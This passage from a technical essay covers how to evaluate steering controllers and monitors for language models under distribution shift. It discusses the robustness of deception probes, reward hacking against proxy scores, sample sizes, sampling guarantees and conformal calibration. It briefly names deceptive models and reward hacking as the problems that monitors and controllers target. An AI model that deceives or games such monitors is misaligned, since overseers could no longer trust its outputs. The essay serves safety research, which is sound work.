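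Robust design also needs a range for the sensor's errors. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes for deception failed when the writing style changed, but that training on varied styles restored them. The retrained probes ranked a deceptive text above an honest one about 98% of the time on styles left out of training. This shows that a designer can widen the range along a dimension someone has thought of, such as writing style. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, instead restricted their probes to a few directions computed from contrasting characters, and these generalised better across ten datasets than probes on the full activations.

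However, a single sensor meant to cover everything can perform worse than sensors chosen for each case. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a universal deception probe improved the same kind of ranking score by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception could have improved it by 0.108, but that requires knowing the type in advance.

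Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to false feedback by adding swapped tests to the training data. One version of Qwen3 8B had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4% over eight revisions, but with the extra training it rose from 47.7% to 50.5%. The false tests in training were of the same kind as those in the evaluation, so the result shows robustness within the stated range. On a separate coding benchmark, the extra training lowered the model's final score by half a point. They see this as a trade-off, but the other model they trained gained about a point on the same benchmark.

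*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a model against every plausible scoring rule that correlates well enough with the true objective. This set of rules is precisely defined, but the correlation depends on the distribution of outputs used to measure it, so a rule that tracks quality closely on essays may not do so on contracts.

### Re-estimating the system during use

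*Adaptive control* measures the response while the system runs and adjusts the gain. In the loop with a response of 3, the first correction of 8 moves the error from 10 to −14. The controller can then calculate the response as $24/8 = 3$, set the gain to one third and remove the remaining error with the next correction.

Estimating $b$, the effect of a unit correction, during use requires corrections large enough to stand out from disturbances. If a disturbance $w$ occurs at the same time as a correction $u$, the estimate is $b - w/u$ instead of $b$. With a true $b$ of 3 and a disturbance of 2, a correction of 8 gives an estimate of 2.75, but a correction of 0.5 gives −1, which would make the controller reverse its direction. Estimation also takes many steps. A forward pass has only a few dozen layers, while a long answer has hundreds of tokens, so an adaptive version of Eshraghi and colleagues'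 controller seems more practical than one that has to learn between layers.

Re-estimation can repair only faults that show up in the measured error. A wrong estimate of the response makes the error oscillate or shrink too slowly, and a correction at its limit leaves some measured error. But a sensor offset or a badly chosen setpoint can leave a measured error of zero, in which case finding the fault requires an independent measurement.

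That measurement may require fairly few labelled examples. In *Pause and Reflect*, recalibration with 25 labelled prompts from the new dataset brought the error rate back under control in every case, although the models then answered fewer questions. The method needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ labelled prompts for a target error rate $\alpha$, which is 19 prompts for a target of 5% and 99 for 1%. With fewer, it abstains on every question. An operator who moves a chatbot into a new market can collect that many examples, but a controller can't do so when an unfamiliar request arrives mid-conversation, and it may not detect that the request is unfamiliar.

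### Why a bound on the shift is hard to state for text

An aircraft designer can design for every weight between an empty plane and a full one, but text has no comparable scale. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewording may leave it unchanged. The distance between activations isn't a reliable measure either, because a small change in a direction to which the output is very sensitive can affect it more than a large change in a direction to which it is less sensitive.

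One could try to bound the shift between whole distributions. If the total variation distance between the calibration inputs and the new inputs is $d$, then

$$\text{new failure rate} \le \text{calibration failure rate} + d,$$

since no event can change its probability by more than $d$. With a calibration failure rate of 1% and a distance of 0.05, at most 6% of new inputs fail. But English and Korean prompts hardly ever coincide, so the distance between them is close to 1 and the bound allows every Korean prompt to fail. It would allow this even if the controller worked perfectly in Korean.

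A useful bound must depend only on differences that affect the controller, such as a weaker response to steering, and not on those that don't, such as the alphabet. Finding out which differences matter requires testing the controller on the new kind of input. A later prompt can also produce a larger response than any of 50 test prompts did, particularly when a hostile user keeps searching for one.

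## What evidence would show that control makes a model more reliable on new inputs?

Suppose a company has calibrated a controller on English questions to reduce abusive replies from its chatbot, and now wants to offer the chatbot in Korean. A few hundred Korean prompts may be enough to show that the controller reduces abusive replies in Korean. Showing that feedback works better than a fixed correction can take fifty times as many, because the difference between the two might be small.

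### Fixing the test in advance

Before collecting results, the researchers should write a plan that defines the shift. Here the language changes, while the topics, format and system prompt stay the same. The plan should also state the outcome measure, the versions they will compare and the smallest improvement that would matter.

Experimenters need four separate sets of prompts. They use one English set to compute the steering direction, a second to choose the setpoint, the gain and any thresholds, and a third to measure the in-distribution failure rate. They use the Korean set to measure the out-of-distribution failure rate, and should not run the controller on it until all the controller's settings are final.

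Breaking this rule can create an improvement out of nothing. Suppose twenty settings all have a true failure rate of 5%, and the researchers try each on 400 Korean prompts. Each measured rate then has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the twenty will show a rate of about 3%. (Settings tested on the same prompts have correlated errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller.)

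If the controller fails in Korean, its designers can use the results to repair it. Korean then becomes part of the calibration data, so they need to test the controller in a language they haven't used before they can claim that it works in new languages.

### Four rivals for the controller

The researchers run five versions of the model on the same Korean prompts. The failure rates below are invented:

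| Version | Rival explanation it tests | Abusive replies |
|---|---|---|
| No control | the Korean prompts provoke little abuse anyway | 10% |
| Repeated sampling with equal computing cost | extra attempts remove the failures | 8% |
| Yoked: corrections computed for other prompts | the size and timing of the corrections matter, but not their match to the error | 7% |
| Best fixed correction of equal average strength | any push this strong in a good direction works | 6.5% |
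| Feedback controller | | 6% |

The fixed correction needs as much tuning as the controller got, or the comparison rewards effort. Its strength is harder to match than it seems, because two methods of equal average strength in English may differ in Korean. The simplest solution is to run two fixed corrections, one matched to the controller's average strength on English prompts and the other to its average on the Korean ones. The second has information that no designer would have in advance, so a controller that still beats it has passed a stricter test. (In the music experiment, feedback lost such a comparison on note length.)

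Repeated sampling matters most as a baseline for controllers that revise drafts. A fair baseline for CyberCorrect, for example, would generate about fifteen independent answers per task and use the controller's own sensor to choose among them. Otherwise, gains that the sensor could have produced alone may be attributed to feedback. Activation controllers add little computation, so their baseline may be a single ordinary answer.

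The yoked version replays the corrections that the controller computed for another, randomly chosen Korean prompt. The name comes from animal-learning experiments in which one animal receives rewards or shocks at times that depend on another animal's behaviour. Yoking keeps the size, variety and timing of the corrections and removes only their connection to the current error. The answer to the other prompt should be about as long, so that the corrections don't run out halfway.

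A yoked correction can also do harm, for example when a prompt that needed no correction receives a large one. A controller that beats the yoked version but not a fixed correction may do so only because of that harm, so the study needs both comparisons. In the table, control lowers the failure rate by 4 points and a fixed correction lowers it by 3.5, so feedback accounts for at most half a point of the improvement.

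### Judging the replies

The outcome measure has to be independent of the controller's sensor. Otherwise a controller can score well by steering the text towards faults the sensor doesn't detect. The best judges would be Korean speakers who don't know which version of the model wrote each reply. If there are thousands of replies, a classifier trained on different data from the sensor can judge most of them, as long as Korean speakers check a random sample of its verdicts.

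Even a fairly accurate classifier makes rare failures much harder to study. Suppose it detects 90% of abusive replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. True rates of 1% and 0.5% then become measured rates of 1.89% and 1.45%. The difference hardly changes, but most of the flagged replies are false alarms, and their random variation nearly triples the number of prompts the study needs.

A controller that made the chatbot refuse every Korean request would reduce abuse to zero, so the study also needs harmless requests. Some should look suspicious, such as a request to explain an insult in a novel. The researchers should report how often each version refuses the suspicious-looking requests and how well it answers ordinary questions.

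Researchers should also decide in advance how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. Finding no significant loss is weak evidence if the test is small. At an accuracy of about 70%, comparing two versions on separate sets of 500 questions gives a 95% margin of error of about 5.7 points either way on the difference, so the test could miss a real loss of 5 points.

### Letting users and tools react

Recorded user messages stay the same when the model's reply changes, so researchers should test each version of the model with its own users, simulated or real. If the model uses tools, the tools should return the results of its own actions. The conversations diverge after the first reply, so researchers should treat each conversation, not each reply, as the unit of analysis.

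In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey systems in which a language model supervises and helps to control a robot, a vehicle or a communication network. They similarly call for closed-loop benchmarks that take stability into account, to replace evaluations that are mostly open-loop and confined to simulation. None of the benchmarks they discuss scores whether the whole system stays stable when the language model makes mistakes.

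Du and Chan also explain why such a benchmark is needed. If a machine's inner control loop is input-to-state stable and the language model's errors are bounded, the machine's deviations are bounded too. But nobody has a reliable bound on the errors, since a model can be confident and wrong. Du and Chan therefore present the argument as a design template rather than a theorem.

A similar benchmark for controlled language models could insert the same disturbance, such as a hostile message at the tenth turn, into many conversations. It would then record the model's largest deviation from its target, the number of turns it takes to return, and the share of conversations in which it never returns. Two models can have the same average failure rate even if one recovers slowly and the other fails occasionally but recovers at once.

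### How many inputs does the study need?

If a controlled model produces no failures in $n$ independent trials, its failure rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which such a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A model that fails once in 400 replies on average would still have an 8% chance of passing all 1,000 trials.

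Comparing two versions takes more data. For a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*), the number of inputs per version is roughly

$$n = 7.85\;\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A-p_B)^2},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two failure rates. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, offers a calculation of this kind. The table applies the formula to the invented failure rates, and to the earlier example in which control lowered in-distribution failures from 4% to 1%:

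| What the study has to show | Difference | Inputs per version |
|---|---|---|
| Control lowers common failures | 10% against 6% | about 720 |
| Control lowers rare failures | 1% against 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| Control narrows the OOD gap | 6 points against 5 | about 15,300 on each of the two test sets |
| Feedback beats a fixed correction | 6.5% against 6% | about 36,800 |

Showing that control narrows the gap takes a lot of data because the comparison involves four failure rates, each with its own random error. The last row shows why small studies so often find two steering methods about equally good.

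Running every version on the same prompts reduces the number needed, because some prompts are hard for all versions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends computing the difference between two versions on each question and analysing those differences. Suppose that the fixed correction and the feedback controller both fail on 5% of prompts, only the fixed correction fails on another 1.5%, and only the feedback controller fails on another 1%. The failure rates are still 6.5% and 6%, but the study now needs about 7,800 prompts, each run on both versions, instead of 36,800 per version.

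The researchers can also collect several answers to each prompt. Miller's general formula shows how much this helps:

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\;\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}.$$

The squared term in front is the 7.85 from before, and $\delta$ is the difference to be detected. $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per prompt, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much repeated answers to the same prompt vary. $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from prompt to prompt. More answers per prompt shrink the $\sigma$ terms, but only more prompts can compensate for $\omega^2$.

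*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared the randomness of models' answers with the variation between questions for many pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the randomness was usually larger, so averaging several answers to each question helped a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem could detect was about 11 points. Pairing reduced this to 8, and pairing with averaged answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. These figures come from ordinary accuracy tests. If a failure occurs only with a few unusual prompts, the measured failure rate depends mainly on which prompts the researchers include.

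Comparing the controller with several rivals increases the chance of a false positive with each extra test. evalci can correct for this across all pairs of models. Researchers need the correction if they plan to report any comparison that succeeds, but not if their claim requires the controller to beat every rival, because one lucky result is then not enough.

### Many answers from few prompts

A thousand answers to fifty prompts contain less information than a thousand answers to different prompts. If a prompt makes the model abusive once, it will probably do so again. *GYROval* (2026) cites a standard formula from survey statistics for this loss, the *design effect*:

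$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1),$$

where $\bar n$ is the average number of answers per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7. The thousand answers are then worth about 150 independent ones, and if none of them is abusive, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 2% instead of 0.3%. In the worst case, a correlation of 1, there are only 50 independent trials and the bound is 5.8%. A run without failures gives no information about $\rho$, so a cautious researcher would count prompts.

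Related questions cause the same problem. Miller calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. For MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error was 1.9 times as large. A team that translates 500 English prompts into ten languages therefore doesn't have 5,000 independent prompts.

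The same reasoning limits any claim about new inputs in general. If a controller works in five languages chosen at random, it may still fail in up to 45% of all languages, because a controller with that failure rate would pass all five tests about 5% of the time ($0.55^5$). Testing thousands of prompts per language doesn't change this. To show with 95% confidence that a controller works in at least 95% of languages, it would have to work in all 59 of 59 randomly chosen languages. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for grouping. With 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% can have a true rate of 8% to 12%.

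### What a guarantee from sampling adds

Cheng and colleagues designed GenCtrl to replace loose claims of control with statements with a known level of confidence. It treats the model as a black box, samples many conversations and records which outputs occur.

To estimate what a model can reach from one conversation opening, GenCtrl divides the range of outputs into $N$ bins and ignores bins with a probability below $p$. The chance that $m$ conversations all miss a particular bin of probability $p$ or more is at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance that they miss at least one such bin is then at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, one needs

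$$m \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)},$$

and at least $N$ conversations in any case. With ten levels of formality and $p = \delta = 0.05$, this gives 104 conversations. In a check with Gemma3-4B, about 40 would have been enough. With a single bin called "failure", the formula becomes the calculation for a run without failures.

In an example about toxicity with 8 bins, $p = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, Cheng and colleagues recommend 2,204 samples, but the formula gives 5,073. They seem to have mixed base-10 and natural logarithms. With 2,204 samples, the bound on the chance of missing a bin is 88% instead of 5%.

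To find out what a model can reach from nearly every opening, GenCtrl repeats the procedure for $k$ random openings and keeps only the bins that turned up for all of them. A second theorem gives the number of openings:

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(\varepsilon\,\delta_C)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here $1-\alpha$ is the share of openings from which a bin should be reachable, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta_C$ is the risk from sampling too few openings. For 90% of openings, a 5% error and 95% overall confidence, one possible plan is to sample 64 openings and run 198 conversations from each, or about 12,700 in total.

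The proof of this theorem has a gap. It assumes that the estimated sets contain only bins with a probability of at least $p$, but they contain every bin that turned up at least once. Suppose a bin has a probability of 6% from half of the openings and 4% from the other half. With $p$ at 5%, it counts as reachable from only half of them. Yet 198 conversations from any one opening will almost always hit it, and the probability that it appears in the estimated sets for all 64 openings is 99%.

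If a bin turned up from all 64 openings, we can still conclude that, very probably, at least 90% of openings would lead to it at least once in 198 conversations each. But its chance of turning up in a single conversation may be only 2%.

A model that can produce every output may still not produce the one requested. Two image generators covered the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues therefore report separately how closely the output follows the request.

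The experiments with language models show that success on one task implies little about success on another. With five worked examples and up to five turns, Qwen3-4B covered the full range of formality but only 7% of the range for average word length. Gemma3-4B covered 61% of that range and 80% of text lengths from one to ten characters, but it couldn't reliably produce both even and odd numbers on request.

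The guarantee holds only for the distribution that the researchers sampled. In the formality experiment, another language model, Mistral-7B, wrote the openings, and the requested scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proof concerns how often draws from these sources would miss an output, so it doesn't apply to an angry message in Korean. To get a guarantee for Korean, the researchers would have to run all the conversations again with Korean openings. That guarantee would be just as strict, but Korean would no longer be an unseen language.

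### Conformal guarantees under shift

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's uncertain answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For multiple-choice questions, one can score each option as 1 minus the probability the model gives it. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score among the correct options. On a new question, the method keeps every option that scores at or below the threshold.

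The guarantee rests on *exchangeability*, which means that all orderings of the 100 scores (99 old and one new) are equally likely. The new score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct option. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the model. However, a set may be too large to be useful, and because the 90% is an average, results can be much worse for one kind of question.

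Exchangeability can fail even if the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights. They tested eight small models on four question datasets, in twelve combinations of settings. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, they kept the test settings fixed and varied the calibration settings. When the two matched, the prediction sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When they differed, this fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

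Lowering the temperature after calibration can make a conformal threshold exclude the correct option. Suppose there are two options, and the model's raw score for the correct one is 2 lower than for the other. At a temperature of 2, the correct option has a probability of 27% and a conformal score (one minus the probability) of 0.73. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability is 1.8% and its conformal score is 0.98. A threshold of 0.8 calibrated at the higher temperature would therefore include the correct option at that temperature but exclude it at the lower one.

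Activation steering also changes a model's probabilities. Doula and Mühlhäuser didn't test it, but the same argument applies, so anyone who adds a controller should recalibrate with it switched on. A controller that steers more strongly on unfamiliar inputs may shift the scores again when the inputs change. The size of the effect would be hard to predict, since the same kind of mismatch in Doula and Mühlhäuser's experiments caused severe failures for some models and datasets, and overly cautious prediction sets for others.

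One remedy is to calibrate a threshold for each expected combination of settings and use the largest. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this keeps the guarantee for every combination on the list, though it makes the sets larger. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) deals with changes in the mix of inputs, such as more medical questions and fewer legal ones, by using a classifier to work out which group an input belongs to. In a test on detecting false statements by language models, both this method and the standard one came close to their target on average, but the standard one varied more from case to case. Such methods help with a new mix of known groups or settings, but they offer no guarantee for a group or setting that was missing from the calibration data.

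### Matching claims to evidence

The stronger the claim about a controller, the more comparisons and the more varied inputs it needs:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Control lowers failures after a named shift | controlled and uncontrolled versions on the same untouched inputs, with an independent measure |
| Control narrows the OOD gap | all four failure rates, and an error margin for the change in the gap |
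| Feedback causes the improvement | a lead over the fixed correction, repeated sampling and the yoked version |
| Users get a better chatbot | acceptable refusals and capability, in conversations where users and tools react |
| The failure rate is below a stated limit | a bound from fresh, independent inputs of the same kind, with the final settings |
| Control works on new inputs in general | success in dozens of randomly chosen languages, topics or sources that played no part in the design |
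| Control withstands attack | attackers who know the controller, see its replies and can try again, within a stated budget |
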